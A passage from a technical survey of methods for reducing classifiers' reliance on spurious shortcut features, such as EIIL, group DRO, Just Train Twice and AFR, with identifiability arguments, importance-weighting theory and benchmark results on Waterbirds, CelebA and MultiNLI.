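| Feature 1 is the core feature | 2 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Feature 2 is the core feature | 1 | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Feature 2 is the core feature | 2 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In the combined data, both features match the label in 63.75% of the examples, only feature 1 does in 11.25%, only feature 2 does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. These shares are the same under both processes, so even an unlimited number of examples wouldn't show which process produced the data.

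Lin and colleagues prove that this can happen with any data of this general kind. Write $v$ for the core feature, $s$ for the shortcut and $y$ for the label. The rules of probability allow us to write their joint distribution as

$$P(v,s,y)=P(s)\,P(y\mid s)\,P(v\mid s,y).$$

We can read the right-hand side as a process that draws the shortcut $s$ first, then the label using $s$, and then the old core feature using both. This process produces exactly the same data as the original, but the label now depends directly on $s$, which makes $s$ the core feature. A method that uses only inputs and labels therefore can't identify the core feature correctly under both this process and the original.

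The theorem doesn't account for how plausible the second recipe is. That recipe would be absurd for Waterbirds, since we know that people named the species by looking at the bird. But the pictures don't show how the labels were made. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty for methods that choose which unlabelled examples a person should label next. These methods score examples by their inputs, and the inputs alone aren't enough to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

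### The same upweighting can cure or harm

Lin and colleagues don't work out what upweighting would do in their example, but their figures are enough for the calculation. A biased model that uses feature 2, the better predictor, is wrong on 15% of the examples. Feature 1 is right on three quarters of these, or 11.25% of the data. If we multiply the weight of the error set by $\lambda$, feature 1 becomes the better predictor when

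$$0.6375+0.1125\lambda>0.85,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda>\frac{0.2125}{0.1125}\approx1.9.$$

At $\lambda\approx5.7$, feature 2 matches the label in half of the weighted data, so it is useless, while feature 1 still matches the label in 75%. Above $\lambda=17$, the error set has so much weight that the best rule is to predict the opposite of feature 2.

Suppose the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time after deployment. If feature 2 is the shortcut, a factor between 1.9 and 17 raises the final model's accuracy from 10% to 75%. If feature 2 is the core feature, the same factor lowers accuracy from 85% to 10%. The training data, the biased model, the error set and the final model are the same in both cases.

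Lin and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits in two classes and two colours. The core feature is the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. Both datasets use the percentages from the example above. In the test data, the shortcut matches the label 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
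|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, core feature only | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Inferred environments (EIIL) | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Known environments (IRM) | 66.4 | 84.7 |

The two methods without environment labels each fail on one of the datasets. EIIL, described below, fits the calculation well, since it switches from colour to shape even where colour is right. Learning from Failure is a weaker illustration because it relies mostly on colour in both datasets. It therefore gains only 7 points over ordinary training where colour is the shortcut and loses only 6 where colour is right. Its failure where colour is the shortcut may be due more to noisy labels than to the theorem, because a quarter of the images that the colour rule gets wrong have labels that also contradict the shape.

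The last row shows how much the missing information is worth. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. Consider a classifier that follows a single feature with confidence $p$, which corresponds to log-odds of $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the feature is right on a share $a_e$ of environment $e$, then scaling the classifier's output up slightly changes the average loss there at a rate of

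$$s\,(p-a_e).$$

IRM penalises any rate other than zero. In the first process, a classifier that follows feature 2 with 85% confidence is overconfident in environment 1 and underconfident in environment 2, with rates of $+0.09$ and $-0.09$. A classifier that follows feature 1 with 75% confidence has a rate of zero in both environments. In the second process the features' roles are reversed, so the penalty identifies the core feature in both processes.

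### Inferring environments from a biased model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to get the same benefit when nobody has recorded the environments. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ordinary training. It plays the part of the biased model.
2. Freeze it, and divide the training examples into two environments so that the IRM penalty for this model is as large as possible.
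3. Train the final model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model uses only a two-valued shortcut, the division that violates the principle most strongly puts the shortcut-aligned examples, which the shortcut gets right, in one environment and the counterexamples, which it gets wrong, in the other. EIIL is therefore close to Just Train Twice with a different second stage. On CivilComments, where Creager and colleagues used a faster version of step 2, the two environments were exactly the examples the reference model got right and those it got wrong.

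EIIL worked well on the usual benchmarks. On the digits where colour is the shortcut, it reached 68.4%, against 65.5% for IRM with the recorded environments. The recorded environments differ only mildly, with colour right in 80% of the images in one and 90% in the other, whereas an ideal inferred split has 100% and 0%. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with true labels reached 84.6%. On CivilComments, EIIL raised it from 61.6% to 67.0%, while group DRO reached 69.8%.

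Creager and colleagues also found when EIIL fails. They kept colour matched to the label in 85% of the training images and varied the share of wrong labels, which determines how often shape matches the label. With more than 20% wrong labels, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Below 10%, shape was the better predictor, so the reference model learned shape through ordinary training, and EIIL then trained the final model to avoid it. When they replaced the reference model with a rule that used colour alone, EIIL did well at every noise level on the same data, so the failure came from the reference model.

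Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data with a core feature and a shortcut that was right about 85% of the time overall. When the core feature was right 80% of the time, EIIL raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 25.8% to 49.2%. When the core feature was right 90% of the time, EIIL lowered that accuracy from 57.3% to 16.8%, so the method does the most harm when the data contain a good core feature and the network finds it.

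### When inferred groups are enough

Even a reference model that relies on shortcuts may not produce useful groups. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that the groups must meet for an invariance method to remove the shortcut. The paper assumes that the core feature and the shortcut are independent given the label.

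The first condition, *falsity exposure*, requires that any cue derived from the shortcut that carries information about the label relate to the label differently in at least two groups. Otherwise the cue looks as stable as the core feature, and the final model keeps it.

A dataset with two shortcuts can violate this condition. Suppose colour predicts the correct label in 90% of the images and a small patch in the corner does so in 80%, independently of colour within each class. A reference model that uses both will follow colour whenever they disagree, so EIIL splits the data by whether colour predicts the correct label. The patch then predicts the correct label in 80% of each group, and the final model learns to rely on it.

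The second condition is *label balance*, which means every group has the same class proportions. Chen and colleagues found that, on MultiNLI, one of EIIL's two groups had 2.87 examples of the first label for each example of the second, while the other group had 0.17. Suppose a core feature points to the right label 75% of the time for both classes. When it points to the first label, it is right about 90% of the time in one group and 34% in the other, so an invariance penalty would discourage the model from using the core feature too.

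Digits with two equally reliable colours and balanced classes meet both conditions, which helps explain why EIIL did so well there.

Chen and colleagues propose SCILL, a method designed to meet both conditions. It sorts examples by the reference model's predicted probabilities and keeps splitting them until, within each group, the prediction is no longer associated with the label. It then reweights the examples so that all groups have the same class proportions. They prove that the best solution is free of the shortcut, but only if the reference model uses nothing except the shortcut and predicts as well as the shortcut allows. The two conditions are necessary for any such method, but the proof that they can be enough assumes that the feature the reference model uses is the shortcut, which is what the engineer wanted to find out.

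The next table shows their results on digits with both a colour and a patch shortcut, using the IRM penalty. Each column uses a different way of choosing the settings and the stopping point. Because a quarter of the labels are wrong, the best possible accuracy is about 75%.

| Method | Chosen on data like the training set | Chosen on data like the test set | Chosen on the inferred groups |
|---|---|---|---|
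| Ordinary training | 50.6 | 54.5 | n/a |
| EIIL | 50.6 | 63.6 | 51.0 |
| SCILL | 62.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| SCILL, true shortcut as reference model | 61.1 | 70.2 | 70.9 |

SCILL does as well when selecting models with its own inferred groups as with test-like data, so good groups can replace labelled validation data when the reference model relies on the shortcuts. With its inferred groups, it scored 69.8% on HANS, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training. But the reference model there used hand-crafted features of sentence structure, so someone had already decided what the shortcut looked like.

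### Simplicity as the extra assumption

Supporters can accept the theorem and reply that they also assume the simple feature is the shortcut. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) defend this assumption explicitly in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. They argue that because brains took millions of years to evolve object recognition and engineers worked on it for decades, a trivial solution is probably a fluke of the dataset. They concede that nobody can be certain which features are shortcuts.

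Their biased model is a network with a single small convolutional layer, which can learn little besides surface cues. They weight the final model's loss on each example by $1-p_B$, as Clark and colleagues did for language. To test the method, they took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and added a cue to 30% of the images in each class, either a short coloured line in the corner or a faint pattern of noise. They then tried to identify the images with the cue from the weights alone.

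With weights from the small network, they sorted an average of 91.5% of all images correctly when the cue was the line and 90.4% when it was the noise pattern. With weights from a full-size network, they sorted 70.0% correctly for both cues, the same as answering "no cue" every time. The simplicity assumption therefore also requires the biased model to be too weak to learn anything except the shortcut.

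Dagaev and colleagues also suggest treating it as a warning sign when a very simple model scores almost as well as a large one. On coloured digits, the simple model came within 3 points of the large one, which scored 99.9% on coloured test images but 38.4% on plain ones. The warning was correct here, but the two models would also score similarly on a task that really is simple, such as naming the colour.

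Lin and colleagues think existing methods succeed, where they do, because of assumptions of this kind, and they ask researchers to state those assumptions. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often the assumption holds. Two of the experiments on real data in *ZIN* give conflicting evidence.

In the first, a classifier had to tell from CelebA photographs whether a person was smiling, with gender as the shortcut. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training, 44.4% with Learning from Failure and 50.5% with EIIL, so the assumption helped almost not at all. In the second, a classifier trained on satellite data from outside Africa had to identify types of land cover in Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, Learning from Failure 61.7% and EIIL 64.8%, so the first model's mistakes evidently did carry useful information in this case.

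Simplicity is a good guide to which feature is the shortcut when the task is perceptually hard and a crude cue happens to correlate with the answer, but a poor one when the intended feature is itself crude or the shortcut is subtle. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that, on a set of face photographs, ethnicity was a more convenient cue than age when both predicted the label equally well. An employer might object to a classifier that uses either. Which feature counts as a shortcut can therefore depend on what people consider acceptable, which no property of the network determines.

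### Information recorded alongside the data

Datasets often include information besides inputs and labels, such as the time and place of a photograph or the name of the hospital on a medical record. The method in *ZIN* uses such information to divide the data into environments, choosing the division that exposes unstable features most clearly.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, the extra information has to meet two conditions. First, once the core features are known, the environments must provide no further information about the label. Second, for every shortcut, there must be some way of dividing the data so that the shortcut's relation to the label differs between environments. A method that can assign each training example to any environment, as EIIL does, violates the first condition. It could put all the waterbirds in one environment and all the landbirds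 in the other, and then every feature would look unstable, including the bird.

In the smiling task, ZIN used other face annotations but not gender. With one annotation, worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It was 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which people may be more likely to see in a smiling face. If so, it broke the first condition, but the method still did better than ordinary training. For land cover, dividing the data by location gave 66.1%, only slightly better than EIIL's 64.8%.

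Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that how much environments differ matters more than how many there are. Data from two dissimilar hospitals may therefore be more useful than data from ten similar ones. The paper defines a measure of this difference, $\gamma$, which is zero if the shortcut's average value, for given core features, is the same in every environment. When $\gamma$ is zero, the core features may be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one class of models in the paper, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required.

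They also construct cases in which the environments do identify the core feature, but finding it would require infeasible computation. This result depends on an unproven assumption that a related problem is hard, and it concerns worst cases. Still, when an invariance method fails on data that should have been sufficient, another possible explanation is that the core feature was too hard to compute.

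### Group labels used for tuning

Most methods for retraining on hard examples get their outside knowledge from a less visible source: the group labels engineers use to choose the settings. To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues chose settings once for the highest average accuracy on the validation set and once for the highest worst-group accuracy on it. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

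| Method | Waterbirds: tuned on average | Waterbirds: tuned on worst group | CelebA: tuned on average | CelebA: tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Just Train Twice loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Every result is below what ordinary training achieves when its settings are tuned on the worst group (72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA). Ordinary training tuned on average accuracy would be a fairer baseline, but this comparison leaves it out.

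The losses occur because using a shortcut that usually works raises average accuracy, so tuning on the average undoes the debiasing. Liu and colleagues found that tuning this way typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters, both of which help a network memorise the counterexamples. Just Train Twice also depends on how long the first model trains. On Waterbirds, it did well when that model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside this range, and the engineer needs some measure of success to find the range.

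In the example with two features, the engineer's choice of which attribute to label determines which feature the method treats as the shortcut. Suppose she defines groups by class and feature 2. A classifier that follows feature 2 gets every example wrong in two of the groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, while one that follows feature 1 scores 75%. Tuning will pick an upweighting factor that makes the model follow feature 1. If she defines the groups by class and feature 1 instead, the classifier that follows feature 1 scores zero and the one that follows feature 2 scores 85%, so tuning will leave the weights unchanged.

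She doesn't need many labels. Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning of Just Train Twice with smaller validation sets.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | 76.0 | 82.2 |

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, compared with 4,795 in the training set, and a twentieth of CelebA's is 993. Accuracy drops only on Waterbirds with a twentieth of the set, or about 60 images, which can leave just a handful in the smallest of the four groups. (The paper's caption attributes the drop to CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.) The lack of a drop on CelebA is surprising. If blond men are as rare in the validation set as in the training set, only eight or nine of the 993 images show blond men, and a single mistake changes the measured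 accuracy for that group by more than ten points. So few images may be enough to reject very bad settings, but they can't reliably separate good ones.

So the labelling takes little work, and the harder part is knowing what to label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer still has to know about the shortcut and define the groups based on it. Methods such as DivDis train several different classifiers and then use the same kind of knowledge to choose among them with a few labels.

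Published comparisons tend to give every method this help. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for instance, selects the model with the highest worst-group accuracy for every method, even those that use no group labels themselves. This treats the methods equally, but an engineer without group labels can't tell from the scores how well a method would perform.

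### Claims to need no group labels

Some recent methods aim to remove this last dependence. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide each class into subsets in several feature spaces and combine the divisions. They report better worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks without labels for the shortcut. Combining several networks should reduce errors specific to one of them. But it can't settle the question in the theorem, because networks that all learn colour first will agree on colour whether it is the shortcut or the core feature. Li, Liu and colleagues also make the fair criticism that a group label may record an attribute other than the shortcut the model uses.

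*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) makes the most explicit claim. It proposes a test that needs "no group annotations at any stage" and no choice of when to stop training the first model. The idea is that a fully trained network classifies the aligned images by a shared rule and memorises the rest one by one, so a small change to an image should flip memorised answers more often than answers based on the rule.

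Kumar trained a network on Waterbirds until it converged, blurred every training image, and flagged the images whose predicted class changed.

| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 (36.6%) were counterexamples. Those 169 were 70.4% of all the counterexamples, whereas the error set of Just Train Twice contained only about half of them. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network on the four resulting sets, sampling each equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, which is 82% of the gain achieved when true group labels defined the four sets and accuracy reached 85.8%.

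The false alarms limit how much this rebalancing can do. Based on the figures in the table, the background would still match the class in about 78% of the images used to train the new network, down from 95% in the original data. With true group labels, it would match in 50%. Consistent with this, accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, while true labels brought it to 89.7%.

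Part of the gain may also come from balancing the classes. Waterbirds make up 23% of the original training set but half of the new network's training set. Kumar doesn't report results for a network trained on balanced classes alone, so we can't separate the two effects.

The theorem implies that the method relies on outside knowledge, which probably enters through the blur. Kumar made the blur strong enough to destroy fine detail, such as the shape of a beak, while preserving coarse structure and colour, such as those of a lake. Blurring therefore tends to change the network's answer if the network relies on the details of the bird, but not if it relies on the background. Choosing a blur amounts to assuming that the shortcut is coarse and the core feature is fine, which is true of Waterbirds. If the shortcut were a photographer's small logo, blurring would erase it and could change the network's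 answers on the aligned images instead.

This explanation competes with Kumar's, in which counterexamples flip because the network memorised them. An engineer could test between the two by labelling some pictures of landbirds on land "waterbird" and training the network until it fits them. The network would have to memorise these pictures, so if Kumar is right, a blur should flip them as often as it flips real counterexamples. That result would support Kumar's explanation but weaken the method, which would then upweight wrong labels.

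Kumar acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary. It comes from one dataset and one training run, without comparing blur strengths or testing other methods under the same conditions. A convincing test would fix the type and strength of the blur in advance, apply them to several datasets over repeated runs, and include Just Train Twice and class balancing as controls. It should also include a version of the digits dataset in which colour is the core feature. A blur leaves colour intact, so a network that correctly relies on colour should keep its answers on most images, and the flagged images would mainly be those where colour disagrees with the label. Giving those images more weight would push the new network towards shape, which is the shortcut in that dataset.

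## Does upweighting change what the network relies on?

Upweighting may not change which feature the final model uses, even if the error set contains every counterexample and nothing else. If a large network memorises the 56 waterbirds on land, their loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 100 makes little difference. The weights then affect the course of training, but the network may still end up at the same perfect fit.

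### Why the weights can fade

The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Suppose the training data is *separable*, meaning that some choice of coefficients classifies every example correctly. Doubling those coefficients leaves the predictions unchanged but lowers the loss, so the coefficients keep growing during training and only their direction matters. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction approaches the *maximum-margin classifier*,

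$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i,$$

which makes the smallest margin in the training data as large as possible.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for why weights don't affect this result. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The copies all have the same margin, so the smallest margin in the data doesn't change, and neither does the classifier that maximises it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops the formal theory and extends it to weights that the model learns during training.

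A short calculation shows how the effect fades. When the margin $m$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and

$$\lambda e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln\lambda)}.$$

Upweighting an example by 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering its margin by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. This reduction is large for a margin of 5 but less than 1% of a margin of 500.

The weights in group DRO and Learning from Failure change during training, so a result for fixed weights doesn't cover them. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a similar result for changing weights. Their simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more coefficients than training examples. With step size $\eta$ and weight $q_i^{(t)}$ on example $i$ at step $t$, each update is

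$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\,\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

However the examples are weighted, each gradient step on a linear model only adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them fits every label, so every weighting that reaches zero training error ends at the same model. When Zhai and colleagues tested this on six images of digits, ordinary training, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same coefficients.

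The argument extends to very wide networks, but the proofs assume that training continues until it converges. For classification, the result for wide networks also requires a penalty on large parameters, because without one the parameters grow without limit and the approximation used in the proof no longer holds.

Wang and colleagues blame the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$ at large margins $m$, with an adjustable $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, upweighting an example by 100 has the same effect as dividing its margin by 100, whether that margin is 5 or 500. In their experiments on CelebA and a class-imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. So weights can affect even a network that fits all its training data, but not with the loss most of these methods use for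 their final model.

### What happens in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to tell cats from dogs and reduced the weight of one class by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random starting points. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine networks, which evens out some of the random variation, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the weights still mattered by the end of training.

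The effect of upweighting can take a long time to fade. With BERT, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, but engineers typically fine-tune the model for three or four. That may be one reason upweighting helps on language tasks such as MultiNLI.

Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes and didn't study a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) come closer to the question here in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They used true group labels to give every group the same total weight, and varied the size of the network. On CelebA, their smallest network couldn't fit all the training data and reached 74.4% test accuracy on the worst group. Networks large enough to fit all the data scored below 40% on the worst group, although their average accuracy was higher.

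Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples a network has to memorise. In Waterbirds, a network that uses only the background has to memorise the 240 counterexamples. If the bird is hard to make out in 10% of the pictures, a network that uses only the bird has to memorise about 480. If training favours the solution with less memorisation, the network will use the background. They prove a version of this for a linear model, where the favoured solution is the one whose coefficients have the smaller squared size. This size grows at most in proportion to the number of counterexamples for a model that uses the shortcut, but at least in proportion to the size of the whole dataset for one that uses only a noisy core feature.

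Deleting examples, unlike upweighting them, changes how many the network needs to memorise. If only 56 Waterbirds images are kept from each group, the background predicts the wrong label for 112 of the 224 images, while the bird is unclear in only about 22. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training data in this way. A large network then reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group, about 10 points better than the small network trained with weights on all the data. Their average accuracy was almost the same.

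Their method needs group labels to decide what to delete. Fazla and Hashemi try to do much the same without those labels by selecting 10% of the training data. Their good result on Waterbirds may be partly because the network has fewer aligned examples to fit.

### Early stopping and strong penalties

Supporters can reply that training of the final model can stop before the weights lose their effect. A network that can't fit every example has to make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. The original group DRO experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show how much this matters. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, and "strong penalty" means a much larger penalty than usual on the squared size of the parameters.

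| Dataset | How the network was trained | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard settings | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard settings | 65.7 | 66.4 |
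| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

A strong penalty or early stopping does not help the worst group by itself. On the two image datasets, it lowers worst-group accuracy in ordinary training, because a network that can't fit every example fails to fit the smallest group. Combined with group DRO, the same restrictions raise worst-group accuracy by 8 to 47 points.

The first row doesn't fit the theory well. Both networks classified every training image correctly, yet group DRO did 17 points better. One possible reason is batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks that rescales the values passed between layers. Byrd and Lipton found that example weights kept some of their effect in networks with this component, though they couldn't explain why. But the CelebA network was of the same type, and group DRO made no difference there.

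Not every restriction works. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored part of the weights' effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They attribute the difference to the penalty keeping the parameters from growing indefinitely, which dropout doesn't do. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty didn't help group DRO for BERT on MultiNLI, so the gain in the table comes from early stopping.

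An upweighting factor of 19 would balance an ideal Waterbirds error set, but its effect on the network depends on how long the network trains and how strong the regularization penalty is. Byrd and Lipton object that engineers have no principled way to choose a penalty that gives the weights their intended effect. In practice, engineers have to tune the factor, the penalty and the stopping time together on data with group labels.

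A small artificial example from Idrissi and colleagues shows the same sensitivity. The data has one core feature, one shortcut that is easier to learn, and 1,200 noise features that a model can use to memorise examples. Sampling the groups equally often produced a model that used the core feature, but its worst-group accuracy fell as training continued. Deleting examples until the groups were the same size also worked, and the exact stopping point mattered less.

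### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2022 that an ordinarily trained network has usually learned the core feature already, and that the fault lies in the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. The methods described so far assume instead that the whole network has to learn the core feature again. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), freezes the rest of the network and retrains the last layer on separate data with the same number of examples from each group.

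*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) lists DFR's worst-group accuracy as 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. DFR retrains only the last layer, which can only combine features that the frozen network already computes. So an ordinary network must represent the bird well, even when its original last layer relies too much on the background.

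An engineer can also diagnose a failing classifier by retraining its last layer on balanced groups. If that fixes the problem, she doesn't need a new network. Otherwise, the representation may lack the core feature, and she probably needs more data or a different pretrained network.

DFR needs group labels for the data it retrains on. Qiu and colleagues' own method, *automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), replaces the labels with the first model's errors:

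1. Split the training data at random into 80% and 20%.
2. Train a network on the 80% in the ordinary way until it converges.
3. Run it on the 20% and record the probability $\hat p_i$ that it gives to each correct label.
4. Retrain only the last layer on the 20%, with more weight on examples where $\hat p_i$ is low.

The weight of example $i$ is

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}},$$

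where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples of class $y$ in the 20%, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method favours poorly predicted examples. At $\gamma=0$, it only balances the classes. At $\gamma=4.4$, within one class, an example with $\hat p=0.05$ has about 52 times the weight of one with $\hat p=0.95$. On Waterbirds, this setting gives each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight.

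Unlike Just Train Twice, AFR doesn't have to stop the first model early. A fully trained network makes almost no mistakes on the images it has trained on, but it still does badly on counterexamples it hasn't seen. So AFR needs the network to rely on the shortcut at the end of training, but not to learn it first.

Retraining only the last layer doesn't rule out fading. In these experiments, the image network's last layer has 2,048 input features, and a fifth of the Waterbirds training set is only 959 images, so the layer could probably still fit them all. Qiu and colleagues guard against this by stopping early and adding a penalty $\lambda\|\phi-\hat\phi\|^2$ that keeps the new last layer $\phi$ close to the original $\hat\phi$.

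The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut is which of two collections an image comes from.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | AFR | DFR (uses group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 86.7 (93.3) | 90.4 (94.2) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 81.1 (88.0) | 82.0 (91.3) | 88.3 (91.3) |
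| MultiNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 72.6 (78.6) | 73.4 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 57.4 (92.6) | 69.3 (91.1) | 68.7 (89.8) | 70.1 (87.2) |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4 (95.3) | 52.3 (64.2) | 56.0 (70.1) | 59.8 (64.2) |

AFR does better than Just Train Twice on four of the five datasets, but only by 1 to 4 points. Qiu and colleagues also took the figures for Just Train Twice from earlier papers instead of running it themselves. The difference in training time is much clearer. On average, AFR took 6% longer than ordinary training and Just Train Twice took 205% longer. Just Train Twice is slow because its strongly penalised first model converges slowly and the repeated examples make each epoch of the second stage longer. AFR also takes little compute to tune, since the engineer can reuse one trained network for every setting of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$.

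On CelebA, AFR scores 6 points lower than DFR. The first model predicts two groups poorly, and one of them is 14 times as large as the other, so the larger group gets most of the added weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to choose better weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. Retraining the same layer on the same data with weights from true group labels reached about 86%. This suggests that AFR is limited on CelebA by the information in the first model's errors, and that a better weighting formula wouldn't remove that limit.

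### Balancing the classes instead

Part of AFR's gain comes from the class factor $\beta_y$. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues found a large improvement over ordinary training even with $\gamma=0$. An engineer could therefore test how much of the benefit comes from balancing the classes alone, which doesn't require a first model.

Idrissi and colleagues compared several simple ways of balancing classes or groups with more complicated methods. In the table, "weights" means sampling each class or group equally often, and "deletion" means discarding examples until every class or group is the size of the smallest. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent, and every method was tuned using group labels.

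| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class weights | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class deletion | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group weights | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
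| Group deletion | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

On average, class weights do 2 points better than Just Train Twice and take about half as long per epoch. The comparison is a little unfair to Just Train Twice, because every method got 50 random tuning attempts and it has six settings to tune instead of four. Its CelebA result also had a large standard deviation between runs, at 7.7 points. But even if Just Train Twice matched class weights, using the first model's errors would have given no improvement over them.

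In the Waterbirds column, class weights, Just Train Twice and well-tuned ordinary training all reach about 86% worst-group accuracy. Yet with class weights, the background still matches the class in 95% of the weighted data, because 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. A worst-group accuracy of 86% is therefore not enough to conclude that upweighting counterexamples made the network stop using the background.

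Group labels seem to help, though less than one might expect. Balancing the groups, by either weighting or deleting examples, beats class weighting by 2 to 3 points on average. On MultiNLI, the exception, group DRO beats both group-balancing methods by more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because so few of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain the negation shortcut.

### Larger pretrained models

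Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *A^2*, a paper on *vision transformers*, which are networks that divide an image into patches and learn how much to attend to each one. They argue that all these methods act too late, after the shortcut has entered the network's representation, and propose removing the background before the image reaches the classifier. A small pretrained transformer picks out the patches it attends to most, and a larger one processes only crops around them. They use a small model to choose the patches because, in the families of self-supervised models they tested, the smaller ones kept more of their attention on the main object.

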